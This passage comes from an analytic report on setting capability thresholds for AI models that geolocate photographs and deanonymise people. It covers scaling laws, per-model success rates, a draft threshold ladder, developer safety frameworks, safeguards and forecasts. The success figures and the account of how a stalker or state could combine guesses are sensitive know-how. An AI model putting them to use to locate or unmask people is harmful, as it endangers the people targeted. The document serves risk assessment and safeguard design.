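If the tail is light, the natural place for a developer's threshold is just below the steep part of the curve, with a wide safety margin because one new model might cross the whole steep part. If the tail is heavy, no level of ability separates safe models from dangerous ones, so the developer has to decide how many identified people are too many and set the threshold from that. Nobody can settle in advance which case applies to AI identification in general, so γ has to be measured for each method. A new model that extracts different facts may change γ as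 well as *h*.

Where the steep part falls also depends on the size of the pool. With a light tail and 15 bits, a method identifies 7% of people in a pool of a million, but 93% of the 3,000 employees in the earlier hospital example. A model could therefore fail a test that uses a large pool of internet users and still let the blogger's employer identify her.

Rocher and colleagues found that some identification methods lose accuracy much faster than others as the pool of people grows. Recognising authors by their writing had a γ of 0.33 and recognising phone users by whom they contact had a γ of 0.43, and both methods lose accuracy quickly once the pool exceeds 100 to 1,000 people. For a set of browser settings, γ was 0.68 and the predicted κ was 75% among four billion devices. A face recognition system had a γ of 1.0. In a pool of 100 it was about as accurate as the methods for writing and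 contacts, but the law predicts that it would identify 62% of all 7.53 billion people from one photograph. The test measured a slow decline in accuracy up to a million faces, but the forecast goes far beyond that range, so the 62% figure deserves little trust.

### Straight lines for language models

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* uses a simpler method of extrapolation. The researchers repeated their search for the Hacker News accounts of LinkedIn users with smaller pools and measured recall at 90% precision. It was 90% with ten candidates, 82% with 100 and 68.3% with 1,000, and was still 55.2% with 89,000. They then fitted a straight line against the logarithm of the pool size *N*:

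recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log<sub>10</sub> *N*.

Recall falls by about nine percentage points with every tenfold increase in the candidate pool. On this line, projected recall is 45% at a million candidates and 27% at 100 million.

Earlier researchers often fitted convenient curves in this way. Rocher and colleagues distrust the practice because a curve can match every measurement and still be wrong outside their range. One alternative they tested was a polynomial in log *n*, of which a straight line is the simplest case. For machine-learning methods and a pool ten times larger, its typical error was 26.2 points, worse than a random guess (19.1). But on face recognition it did almost as well as their own law, 11.5 points against 10.8, according to the paper's supplement. Simple curves are least harmful when accuracy declines slowly, as it does in the Hacker News test.

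The choice of curve still matters when extrapolating to much larger populations. The last column below uses the heavy-tailed form of the scaling law (γ = 1), with recall substituted for κ.

| Candidates | Measured | Straight line | Heavy-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 71.7% | 70.9% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 62.8% | 62.7% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 54.4% | 55.9% |
| 1 million | – | 45.1% | 49.1% |
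| 100 million | – | 27.4% | 38.5% |

Both fit the measurements about equally well. Their projections differ by four percentage points at a million candidates and by eleven at 100 million. A projection of 40% to 55% at a million seems reasonable, since that pool is only 11 times larger than the one tested. A pool of 100 million is more than a thousand times larger than the one tested, and the scaling law hardly beat guessing when extrapolated that far. A straight line must also reach zero eventually. For the version without the model's reasoning step, it does so at about seven million candidates, although a few people with very unusual profiles would presumably still be identified in a pool of that size.

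The researchers made a second projection from Reddit accounts they had split in two by date. It gives about 35% recall at a million candidates, but it is based on only three pool sizes, and they call it coarse.

### Why recall at fixed precision is not κ

Treating recall as κ is acceptable for comparing the shapes of curves, but κ requires an answer for every target, whereas recall at 90% precision lets the system discard doubtful answers.

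The classical method in the Hacker News test ranked the right account first for 5.1% of targets (κ = 0.051), but its recall at 90% precision was only 0.1% because its scores did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Language models are much better at making this distinction, but they vary. When Wen and Li kept only the names in which a model expressed high confidence, precision for the six strongest models with web search rose from 18–45% to 89–97%. The filter kept between 17% and 92% of the correct names, depending on the model.

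Recall at fixed precision can therefore fall in a larger pool because more lookalikes push the right person out of first place, which also lowers κ, or because the model's confidence scores become worse at separating correct guesses from incorrect ones. The scaling law describes only the effect of lookalikes. A developer using the law should record κ as well as recall at fixed precision, by making the system give its best guess for every target. The law also assumes that the target is always in the pool, so the developer has to estimate separately how many false accusations come from searching for people who are absent from it.

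### Recognising people by their writing

Rocher and colleagues thought there was a real risk that someone could use writing to identify a comment's author among the known members of a forum. They thought the same search among all of a country's internet users might work only for a few people with an unusual style or topic.

Less than two years later, Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 the list of 3,672 publicly named reviewers for the 2020 machine-learning conference and asked who had written each of 2,000 anonymous reviews. It was right 76% of the time, compared with 55% without the list. Because some reviewers had kept their names off the list, the highest possible score was 84%. The model therefore identified the authors of about nine in ten of the reviews it could have matched, from a pool much larger than the size at which the 2025 paper predicted that matching by writing would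 fail.

Without a list of candidates, the pool of possible writers has no definite size, though a review of a machine-learning paper rules out nearly everyone outside the field. Identifying Reddit users from their comments is closer to an unrestricted search. Given a single comment, the model named the correct username 31% of the time, and it identified 26% of the 860 users at least once.

The forecast's failure doesn't necessarily mean the scaling law is wrong. The γ of 0.33 came from one older system tested on at most 500 authors. Even within that range, the law was poor at predicting identification from text. Its typical error in forecasts from 50 authors to 500 was 10.8 points, against 13.0 for a random guess. The newer models also use far more information than style. Claude Opus 5.5 named an author of 12% of 34 new papers when given only five keywords about each paper's topic, 53% when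 given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text.

The 2025 paper was right, however, that success would be very uneven. Fable 5.2 identified 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same Reddit community over the previous year, and 2% of comments by people who had not posted there at all. Adding ten million people whose writing was not in the model's training data would probably make little difference to how often it identifies the people it can already recognize, since it would hardly ever name any of the added people. The number of people it can recognize well matters more, and that number depends more on its training data than on a country's population.

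This looks more like a heavy tail than a light one, although nobody has published γ for a language model. When Desai and colleagues raised the model's reasoning effort from lowest to highest, accuracy on the most familiar Reddit accounts hardly changed (88% to 89%). Accuracy rose from 8% to 38% on slightly familiar accounts and from zero to 8% on unfamiliar ones. The slightly familiar group contained only 19 accounts, so its figures are rough. But if different groups of people become identifiable at different times, average accuracy will rise gradually even though an individual writer may lose their anonymity with a single new model.

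## Writing the threshold and deciding what it triggers

A usable threshold names the harm and the people at risk, describes a test and a passing score, and commits the developer to an action. "The model must not be able to find people" can't serve as a threshold because nobody could test whether a model had crossed it. The table fills in ten parts of a threshold for an invented case in which a stranger uses a woman's photographs to try to work out where she spends her time.

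| Part | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | A stranger learns where a private person can regularly be found |
| Target group | Adults who post publicly but have not shared their location |
| Input | 20 unpublished photographs from one account, without coordinates |
| Tools allowed | Web search, maps and street-level imagery |
| Spatial precision | 1 km |
| Success rate | At least four photographs placed correctly, for half of the accounts |
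| Confidence | Three-quarters of the guesses the model marks as reliable are correct |
| Cost per target | $10 or less |
| Comparison with existing tools | At least twice the success rate of an untrained person with a search engine |
| Action triggered | Coarser answers for private scenes, and monitoring for repeated searches for one person |

If the developer leaves a row blank, two honest testers can reach opposite verdicts, for instance because they chose different photographs. The developer also has to try hard to draw out the model's full ability, because a weak attempt makes a model look safe. Developers call this capability elicitation, and seven of the policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* cover it.

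### Twenty photographs

The success rate in the table requires four correct photographs because four points were enough to single out most people in several sets of phone records. Suppose a model places each of the 20 photographs within 1 km with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least four are right is

1 − Σ<sub>*k*=0..3</sub> C(20, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>20−*k*</sup>,

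where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* photographs out of 20.

At the single-photo rates Anthropic measured, the chance of placing at least four of the 20 photographs correctly is 13% for Sonnet 5 (9.9% per photograph), 44% for Kimi K3 (16.7%) and 73% for Mythos Preview (23.7%). Mythos Preview is 2.4 times as likely as Sonnet 5 to place a single photograph correctly, but more than five times as likely to place at least four. The gap widens because four is below Mythos Preview's average of 4.7 correct out of 20 but twice Sonnet 5's average of 2.0.

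Real photographs are not independent, and this can change the result a lot. Some people post street scenes full of signs, while others post pictures of food. Suppose a model locates photographs from half of all accounts at twice its average rate and none from the other half. Or suppose every account shows only five places, with four pictures of each, and the model gets all four pictures of a place right or all four wrong. The last column gives the chance that it finds at least four of the five places.

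| Model | Independent photographs | Half of accounts never located | Only five places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 13% | 29% | 0.04% |
| Kimi K3 | 44% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 73% | 50% | 1.3% |

If accounts differ this much, the fivefold gap between Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5 shrinks to less than twofold, and Kimi K3 is nearly as dangerous as Mythos Preview. If everyone photographs the same few places, no model often finds four of them. A developer can't tell from single-photo scores which case is closest to the truth, so the test has to use whole accounts.

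Even when four guesses are right, the stranger doesn't know which four. Mythos Preview would typically get 15 of the 20 wrong, and there are 4,845 ways to pick four guesses from 20. The stranger can look for someone whose movements fit several of the guesses, but wrong guesses in the right city will fit many bystanders. The template therefore includes a row on confidence. The photographs may also lack times, and four places single out fewer people when the times are unknown.

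The four points must also be matched against phone records. An ordinary stalker has none, so he gets only a list of neighbourhoods to visit. A government may have them. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a consultant for Mali's national security authorities who used Claude to build a system that collects data from the country's mobile operators. A state with such records could use the same four guesses to single out a dissident.

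### A ladder of four levels

One threshold can't cover both a former partner who needs only the name of a town to find someone and a stranger who needs the exact address, so the draft below sets a separate level for each of four kinds of search. The numbers are illustrative, and a developer would have to justify them by estimating the harm.

| Level | Searcher | Requirement | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
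| Town | A former partner who knows the target's habits | 25% of photographs within 25 km | Test whole accounts, and monitor for repeated searches for one person |
| Neighbourhood | A stranger with time to search | 18% of photographs within 1 km | Give coarser answers for private scenes |
| Address | A stranger who wants to turn up at the door | 25% of residential photographs within 100 m | Give precise answers only to verified users, and publish no weights without outside review |
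| Named person | An employer or harasser with a pool of candidates | 25% recall at 90% precision, with one target in ten in the pool, for under $50 per correct name | As for the address level |

The 18% threshold at the neighbourhood level comes from the 20-photograph calculation. A model that places a single photograph correctly 18% of the time has about an even chance of placing at least four of 20 independent photographs correctly. Deriving the threshold this way makes it harder for a developer to look at its own model's scores first and then set the threshold just above them.

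Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol both reach the town level, locating 41.0% and 29.0% of Flickr photographs, respectively, to within 25 km. Gemini-3.8-Flash also reaches the neighbourhood level (24.3%), as do Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, but Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 do not.

Opus 5, at 18.0%, is exactly at the threshold. With 6,000 photographs, the sampling error is about one percentage point either way, so the model's chance of getting four out of 20 could be anywhere from 45% to 54%. A written threshold needs a rule for such cases. A cautious rule would count a model as reaching the threshold if the upper end of its margin of error does, which would include Opus 5 and probably GPT-6.1-Sol (17.2%). The argument for caution is that these models worked without search engines or maps, which an attacker would use.

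No model in these tests comes near the address level. Gemini-3.8-Flash places 7.5% of a mixed set of photographs within 100 m, and photographs of people's homes tend to be harder. A specialised tool such as Raven could reach the address level sooner on interior photographs, so tests for that level should include them as well as street scenes.

Whether models have reached the named-person level depends on the test. The agent that searched for Hacker News users found 67% of them at 90% precision. If only one target in ten had been in the pool, each correct name would have cost between $15 and $60. But precision was barely 90% with every target in the pool, so it would have fallen below the requirement if the agent had named people for even a few absent targets. In the 1,250 real interviews, models consistently named the same person only 3.4% of the time. On present evidence, a developer would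 have to record this level as unresolved and commission a test in which most targets are absent.

*VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) uses five distances: block (0.5 km), street (1 km), neighbourhood (5 km), city (10 km) and region (100 km), and lets the person sharing a photograph choose which to reveal. That suits someone protecting their own pictures, but a developer setting a threshold also needs success rates, because nearly every model will locate some photographs to within half a kilometre.

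### What the developers' frameworks contain

None of the three leading American developers has a capability threshold for privacy inference in its published framework.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns the automation of research. The policy covers catastrophic risk, which Anthropic defines as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic addresses other harms through its rules on use and its research on societal impacts. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

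OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability that could create new risks of severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds research categories for which the company is still developing tests, such as long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks, but privacy is not in either group.

OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability may explain why. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Locating strangers is plausible and measurable, and the harm is irreversible once a stalker learns an address. But privacy inference would probably fail on novelty and severity. OpenAI also handles persuasion outside the framework, by restricting political uses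 and investigating misuse.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise addresses severe risks from high-impact capabilities. The September 2025 version covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, the April 2026 update merged the AI research and misalignment domains. Google DeepMind (2025) uses critical levels to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. The April update added lower "tracked" levels in some domains. A similar lower level would suit privacy inference, which calls for earlier and milder action than a biological weapon does.

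The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which under EU law include privacy. But developers set the risk levels themselves, and the code contains no numerical threshold for privacy. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices align with the code and with California's law on frontier AI.

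Crossing a threshold can trigger stronger safeguards, but developers can also rewrite their thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, so it needed stronger safeguards for release. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its safety framework after Astra came close to that level.

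Anthropic measured how well its models locate people and concluded that developers of closed models clearly need safety measures for the risks it found. But its policy has no privacy threshold, so no score on those tests would require the company to take any particular action.

### Four views of where the line belongs

Some people would set the threshold at an absolute level, as the ladder does. Everyone can see whether a model has reached it, and it doesn't change when a competitor releases a better model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's procedure, which works backwards from an acceptable risk to a level of ability, would give a developer a reason for choosing a particular level. But an absolute level ignores what a searcher could do without the model. For example, if someone's name and address are on sale for a dollar, a model's refusal to find the address doesn't protect them.

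Others would count only the marginal risk over search engines and skilled investigators. This avoids attributing to a model harm that it didn't add, but the baseline can rise with each release. Suppose a developer adds safeguards only if the share of photographs a new model locates to within 1 km is at least ten percentage points higher than the best existing tool's. If untrained people manage 6% and successive models manage 14%, 23% and 32%, no release triggers the rule, even though the last model locates more than five times as many photographs as untrained people do.

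A dated baseline solves this. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons compares a team using the model with the same team in a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A privacy threshold could apply the same comparison to the untrained people in Luo and colleagues' test.

But a dated baseline doesn't show what a safeguard achieves now. If Mythos Preview turned every stalker away, they could download Kimi K3 instead. With independent photographs, the chance of placing four out of 20 would fall from 73% to 44%. If models can't locate half of all accounts, it would fall only from 50% to 47%. Anthropic gave up its earlier commitment to keep its models' absolute risk acceptable, regardless of what others did, for a similar reason. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A developer therefore needs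 to compare its model with the dated baseline to decide whether models have become dangerous, and with today's alternatives to estimate how many people its own safeguards would protect.

A third view is that ability alone doesn't determine harm, so governments and developers should regulate use and the supply of data. Recent misuse supports this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. A threshold that only those models reached would have missed every surveillance case. (The evidence isn't conclusive, because stronger safeguards may have kept such users away from the best models, and Anthropic describes only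 the cases it found notable.)

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* takes this approach. It forbids tracking someone's location without consent, and identifying, unmasking or locating people from anonymous activity in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. It allows journalism that does not serve a forbidden purpose. But the purpose can be hard to tell from the request, because a reporter and a stalker may send the same photograph with the same question. The current version took effect on 12 November, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) attributes some of the policy's new examples to surveillance misuse the company had seen.

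Rules on data supply do not depend on anyone's stated purpose. Without the operators' records, the system in Mali would have had much less data, however good the model. But such rules can't restrain a government that obtains the records under its own authority, or a former partner who needs no dataset.

Finally, some would say the threshold has already been crossed. Anthropic says that current models, including open-weight ones, can help people with hostile aims identify and locate others. All six models scored similarly on its test with tweets, so it considers the core abilities common. By the draft ladder, this view is right about towns, partly right about neighbourhoods and wrong about addresses.

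An absolute threshold is most useful at the address level, because there is still time to prepare safeguards before general-purpose models reach that precision. A town-level threshold would come too late to give any warning, so protection at that level has to come from rules on use, limits on data and safeguards that developers can add now.

### Refusals and coarser answers

Refusing every request to identify where a photograph was taken would be the simplest response, but it would turn away people who want to know where their grandparents were married. GPT-4o's refusals were also unreliable in Luo and colleagues' test. A more selective model would give the exact location of a public landmark but only a rough location for a house.

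In October, *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to do this. People had labelled each photograph with the most location detail a model should reveal: a continent or similar region, a country or city, or a precise place. The researchers found that a model's internal state before it began its answer predicted the label better than the answer itself did. For Qwen3.5-4B, a simple statistical readout of that state was correct for 57.6% of photographs, while the model's answers were correct for 47.3%.

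Their method first places the model's internal state on a scale from permissive to restrictive and uses two cut-off points to choose one of the three levels. Then, while the model writes, it shifts the internal state towards less or more detail, unless the chosen level is a country or city.

The table shows how often answers revealed too much or too little. The alternatives are writing a privacy policy into the model's instructions and fine-tuning the model (training it further on suitable answers).

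| | Llama-3.2-11B: too much | Llama-3.2-11B: too little | Qwen3.5-4B: too much | Qwen3.5-4B: too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40.7% | 20.6% | 43.6% | 9.1% |
| Written policy | 23.9% | 40.7% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Steering | 28.0% | 17.7% | 30.7% | 10.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 12.3% | 27.2% | 13.2% | 22.6% |

The "too little" columns show roughly how often journalists and rescuers, who need an exact place, would get a vague one. On Llama, the written policy protected more people in photographs but doubled the share of answers that were needlessly vague. Fine-tuning protected the most people, but on Qwen it made more than a fifth of answers too vague. Steering protected fewer people and made fewer answers too vague. A developer choosing between these methods is deciding how many useful answers to give up for each harmful one prevented.

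Even with steering, more than four in ten answers were at the wrong level. All four models in the study are small, with at most 11 billion parameters, so large commercial models might do better or worse. The labels also depend only on what the picture shows. A photograph of a bombed apartment block looks residential, but an investigator may need its exact position to document an attack. For many pictures the method allows an answer that names only the city, which can be enough for someone trying to find a former partner.

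### Classifiers and monitoring

A misuse classifier is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks those that look harmful. Anthropic uses classifiers against biological and chemical misuse, and it added more for weapons development after finding that people had misused Claude for it. It expects the new ones to be imperfect because the same engineering skills have harmless uses, a problem that would be worse for geolocation.

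If 1,000 out of a million requests to locate a photograph came from stalkers, a classifier that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would block 900 requests from stalkers and 9,990 from innocent users, or about 11 innocent requests for each one from a stalker. Journalists and rescuers would probably be wrongly blocked more often than other users, since they often ask where a stranger's picture was taken and want an exact answer.

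Anthropic lets some users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. A developer could let newsrooms and rescue services do the same for geolocation. Established organisations would qualify easily, but a freelance reporter in a dangerous country might not. A mountain rescue team would also have to register before anyone went missing.

Monitoring could detect patterns over time that a classifier would miss if it checks each request separately. One request to locate a kitchen window means little, but 20 requests about pictures of the same woman look like stalking. Monitoring works after the fact, though, so by the time a developer detects a surveillance project, the software that the model helped write may already be running elsewhere.

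Monitoring also adds computing overhead, which Constantin puts at about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring of Astra. A company may accept that for a critical cyber risk but not for stalking. Monitoring also intrudes on users' privacy, because the developer has to keep and compare the photographs they send, most of which are innocent.

### Protecting the picture

People can also alter a photograph before they post it. VeilLens uses one model to list the clues that give a location away and another to find them in the picture. The user chooses how much to reveal and which clues to remove, and an image generator paints over them. The first model then checks the result, and the process repeats if the location still shows.

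Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview placed 40.2% of the test photographs within 0.5 km before editing and 14.6% afterwards. Simply asking an image model, GPT-Image-2, to edit the photographs reduced that share to 17.4%, so most of the benefit came from generative editing itself. The more elaborate process added a little more protection and a good deal more control.

Editing has a smaller benefit for a whole account. If 20 photographs are independent and the owner edits them all, the chance that the model places at least four within 0.5 km falls from 98% to 33%. If she edits only ten, the chance is still 85%. Someone who starts protecting new pictures but leaves old ones online gains little.

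Editing also has drawbacks for the person posting. In a study with 25 participants, people preferred the protected picture in 70.7% of responses, but only 13 of the 25 said they would use the tool in everyday sharing. Painting over a shop sign also changes the record of what was there. That hardly matters in a holiday snapshot, but a witness who edits a picture of an attack may destroy the evidence an investigator needs to verify it.

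Zhang and colleagues also tested a much simpler defence, a visible mark on the photograph stating that geolocation is not allowed. It worked best of the four defences they tried, and both the plain models and their agent declined to give a location. But the mark works only if the model follows it. Every clue is still in the picture, and a person looking for the place can ignore the mark.

### Once the weights are public

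A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor requests, suspend accounts or be sure that anyone runs its classifiers. It also can't take the weights back if the model is better at finding people than its tests suggested. Chen and colleagues designed their steering method for an attacker who can only send questions to a model that someone else runs, so it offers no assurance once the weights are public.

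Developers of open-weight models have to apply the threshold before release. They could require the model to stay well below a set level when tested with the search tools and maps that users are likely to add. They could also test whether the model still refuses or gives coarse answers after further training. If it doesn't, they could judge the release by what the model can do without those limits.

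Some protections work whichever model the searcher uses. Nobody can use clues that have been edited out of a photograph. Limits on selling location records and home addresses leave searchers with less data to match to a correct guess. Platforms could remove coordinates from uploaded files and offer to check pictures for revealing details before publishing them. Police and courts can act on stalking without proving which software found the victim. None of this helps much against a victim's former partner who already has copies of her old photographs and knows the places she likes.

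## Forecasting when models will cross the threshold

A developer that needs six months to build a safeguard has to know roughly when models will reach the level that calls for it. The example below uses a neighbourhood level of 30% of photographs within 1 km, because Mythos Preview passed the draft level of 18% in April 2026. Models haven't yet reached the address level, but forecasting when they will requires a series of scores on residential photographs, which the tests described so far don't provide. A model at the 30% level would place at least four of 20 independent photographs within 1 km for 89% of accounts, compared with 73% for Mythos Preview.

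### The procedure

1. Fix one test, with the same photographs, prompts and tools throughout, and one success rate.
2. Collect each model's score and release date.
3. Decide which models count. To forecast when the best model will cross, keep only models that beat every earlier one.
4. Choose a curve that can't fall below zero or rise above 100%.
5. Fit the curve and read off the date when it reaches the threshold.
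6. State an interval around that date.
7. Check the method by hiding the latest results and predicting them from the earlier ones.

The usual choice of curve is an S-shaped one,

*s* = *C* / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*a* + *bx*)</sup>),

where *s* is the share within 1 km, *x* is the date or some other measure of progress, *a* sets the curve's position and *b* its steepness. *C* is the ceiling, the share that a perfect model would achieve. Even after Anthropic's filtering, some of its photographs may show only sea or forest, and nobody could place those to within 1 km. Rearranging the formula gives ln(*s* / (*C* − *s*)) = *a* + *bx*, so a forecaster who assumes a value for *C* can fit a straight line to the left-hand side.

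### Too few points for a date

Mythos Preview's release date comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The research group Epoch AI lists the other models' release dates, along with each model's score on an index of general ability.

| Model | Release date (2026) | Share within 1 km | General index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 23.7% | – |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 23.1% | 162.5 |
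| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 9.9% | 155.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 16.7% | 157.3 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 18.0% | 161.6 |

A straight line fitted to all five shares falls by 29 percentage points a year and reaches zero in early February 2027, which would imply that models could no longer locate any photographs. The line slopes down because Anthropic happened to release its strongest models first. Keeping only record-setting models avoids this problem but leaves only Mythos Preview, and a single point can't determine a trend. Mythos 5 located about 36 fewer of the 6,000 photographs than Mythos Preview, a difference that may be due to chance. If the two models are treated as equal, the trend is flat and never reaches 30%.

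Adding results from older tests doesn't help. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, located 19% of the photographs in a different Flickr collection to within 1 km, nearly twice the share that Sonnet 5 located in Anthropic's test 14 months later. Plotted on one chart, the two results would make it look as if models were getting worse. It would be better for Anthropic to run its test on its older models, which would give it several years of comparable scores.

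### Borrowing a longer trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale and covers models back to 2023. A forecaster can relate the photograph scores to this index and then use the index's trend to estimate when models will cross the threshold. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared.

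Four of the five models have usable index scores. For Mythos 5, we use Fable 5's score, because the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If the fitted curve is allowed to rise to 100%, the log-odds of placing a photograph within 1 km increase by 0.115 per index point. If the index rises 14 points a year, the odds would grow about fivefold annually. The fitted curve reaches 30% at an index score of 166.2, which the index's trend line reaches in late September 2026.

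A simple check is to predict Opus 5's share from the other three models, which came out earlier. The prediction is 21.9% and the actual share was 18.0%, an error equal to about two months of progress. That seems tolerable, but all four models lie within seven index points of each other, so the check is little evidence of how accurate predictions further out would be. With only four points, the 90% interval for the steepness runs from −0.015 to 0.244, which includes zero, where the index would not help predict the share.

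Another test suggests a much weaker relationship. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the index rose by 12.5 points, but the share of Luo and colleagues' photographs that the models located to within 564 m rose only from 13.8% to 17.4%. That implies a steepness of 0.022, about a fifth of the other figure. The last row of the table applies this lower steepness from Mythos 5 onwards. The final column gives each curve's prediction for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

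| Curve | Reaches 30% | Reaches 50% | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, no ceiling | late September 2026 | early April 2027 | 51% |
| S-curve, 60% ceiling | early October 2026 | August 2027 | 43% |
| Straight line | mid-November 2026 | October 2027 | 39% |
| S-curve, 35% ceiling | late December 2026 | never | 33% |
| S-curve, steepness from Luo and colleagues | August 2027 | spring 2030 | 28% |

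The first four curves use the same four scores, and their dates for reaching 30% differ by only three months. For 50%, the earliest date is next April, and at least one curve never reaches it. The ceiling hardly affects the date for a threshold just above the latest scores, but it determines when, or whether, models cross a threshold well above them. The steepness matters for both thresholds and is the hardest quantity to estimate from the data.

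The index can also depart from its trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored 174, against a previous high of 169. The trend line would have reached 174 about five months later, in mid-April 2027, and the score lies at the upper edge of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the model's release date. A new scoring method moved scores by only about one point on average, so it can't account for the gap. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point. The trend's slope also depends on where an analyst starts it. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put the break in April 2024 and found that scores rose about 15 points a year after it.

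### Why location-finding can depart from general ability

Opus 5 and Fable 5 are less than one index point apart, and their uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely. Yet Mythos 5, Fable 5's twin, had a median error on the photographs about a quarter as large as Opus 5's. Anthropic attributes the improvement to better vision and knowledge of the world. A general index also includes skills such as programming, which do little to help a model recognise a pub in Cape Town. A developer could therefore raise a model's photograph score sharply by training it on more street-level pictures, with hardly any change in the index.

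A model can also score higher on the index but be worse at a task that matters for privacy. GPT-5 scored 150.0 and the older o4-mini 146.4, but in Bellingcat's test of August 2025 GPT-5 was clearly worse at locating photographs. In one case o4-mini-high, the same model set to reason for longer, named the right street while GPT-5 named the wrong country. Refusals can widen such gaps because they lower a model's test score without removing its ability. Similarly, for office work, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two models at the top of the index still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

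The index is most useful for forecasting when it tracks the skills the task requires. A developer could build a narrower predictor from tests of vision and geographical knowledge, then check whether it explains the photograph scores better than the index does. Almost any predictor can be made to look good with only four data points, so here too the developer would first need to test the older models.

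### What Bellingcat's three rounds add

Bellingcat has tested three times how well models identify where its own photographs were taken, which gives an independent check on whether the models are improving. In June 2025 it used 25 holiday pictures. In August it repeated the test on more models, leaving out five pictures it had since published. One picture showed a hotel and a Ferris wheel in the Dutch seaside town of Noordwijk. In June, most of the older models recognised the Netherlands but not the town, and several chose Scheveningen, which also has a Ferris wheel. In August, Google's AI Mode became the first to name Noordwijk. By October 2026, Postma and Ramalho found that models had improved markedly, even though the photographs were harder.

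Those results support a rising trend with setbacks, but they don't show how fast it is rising. The first two rounds graded answers from 0 to 10, with full marks for naming the right neighbourhood, trail or landmark. The third used 52 new photographs and measured distances in kilometres. A score of 8 out of 10 can't be converted into a share of answers within 1 km, and nobody can tell how much the harder photographs lowered the October results.

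Running one unchanged model in every round would make the results comparable across rounds. Commercial models are poorly suited to this because companies withdraw them. OpenAI, for example, removed o4-mini-high from its menu when it released GPT-5. A model with public weights stays available, so Bellingcat could run the same copy in 2027 and 2028. If its score fell from 20% to 15% on a new set of photographs, the testers would know that the new set was harder.

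In August 2025, Bellingcat warned in an article republished by GIJN that the ability to geolocate "may plateau or even worsen over time". In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the capabilities it had tested to plateau soon. Neither organization gave a capability level or a date, so nobody can judge whether its forecast was right.

### When the best closed model crosses

Fable 5.2 is already past 30% on the first four curves in the table and just short of it on the fifth. The best closed model therefore most likely crossed the threshold between September and November 2026, though the crossing could come as late as autumn 2027. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 has better vision than its predecessors, which makes an early crossing somewhat more likely. But Gemini-3.8-Flash located only 24.3% of the photos in a different Flickr collection to within 1 km, so the 51% in the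 first row looks too high.

The company could settle which curve is right by running its 6,000 photographs through Fable 5.2. A result near 28% would favour the slow curve, and one near 50% would favour the fast curve. Either result would be more informative than any refinement of the fit, because Fable 5.2 is 11.5 index points above the strongest model used for it.

Release dates also lag behind ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April, and that the public got a model of that class on 9 June. A forecast should state whether it refers to the first model that exists, the first that vetted customers can use or the first that anyone can use.

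### When a model with public weights crosses

The simplest way to forecast when open-weight models will cross the threshold is to add a lag to the date for closed models. An analyst can measure the lag by finding how long ago a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, Raschka found a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American one.

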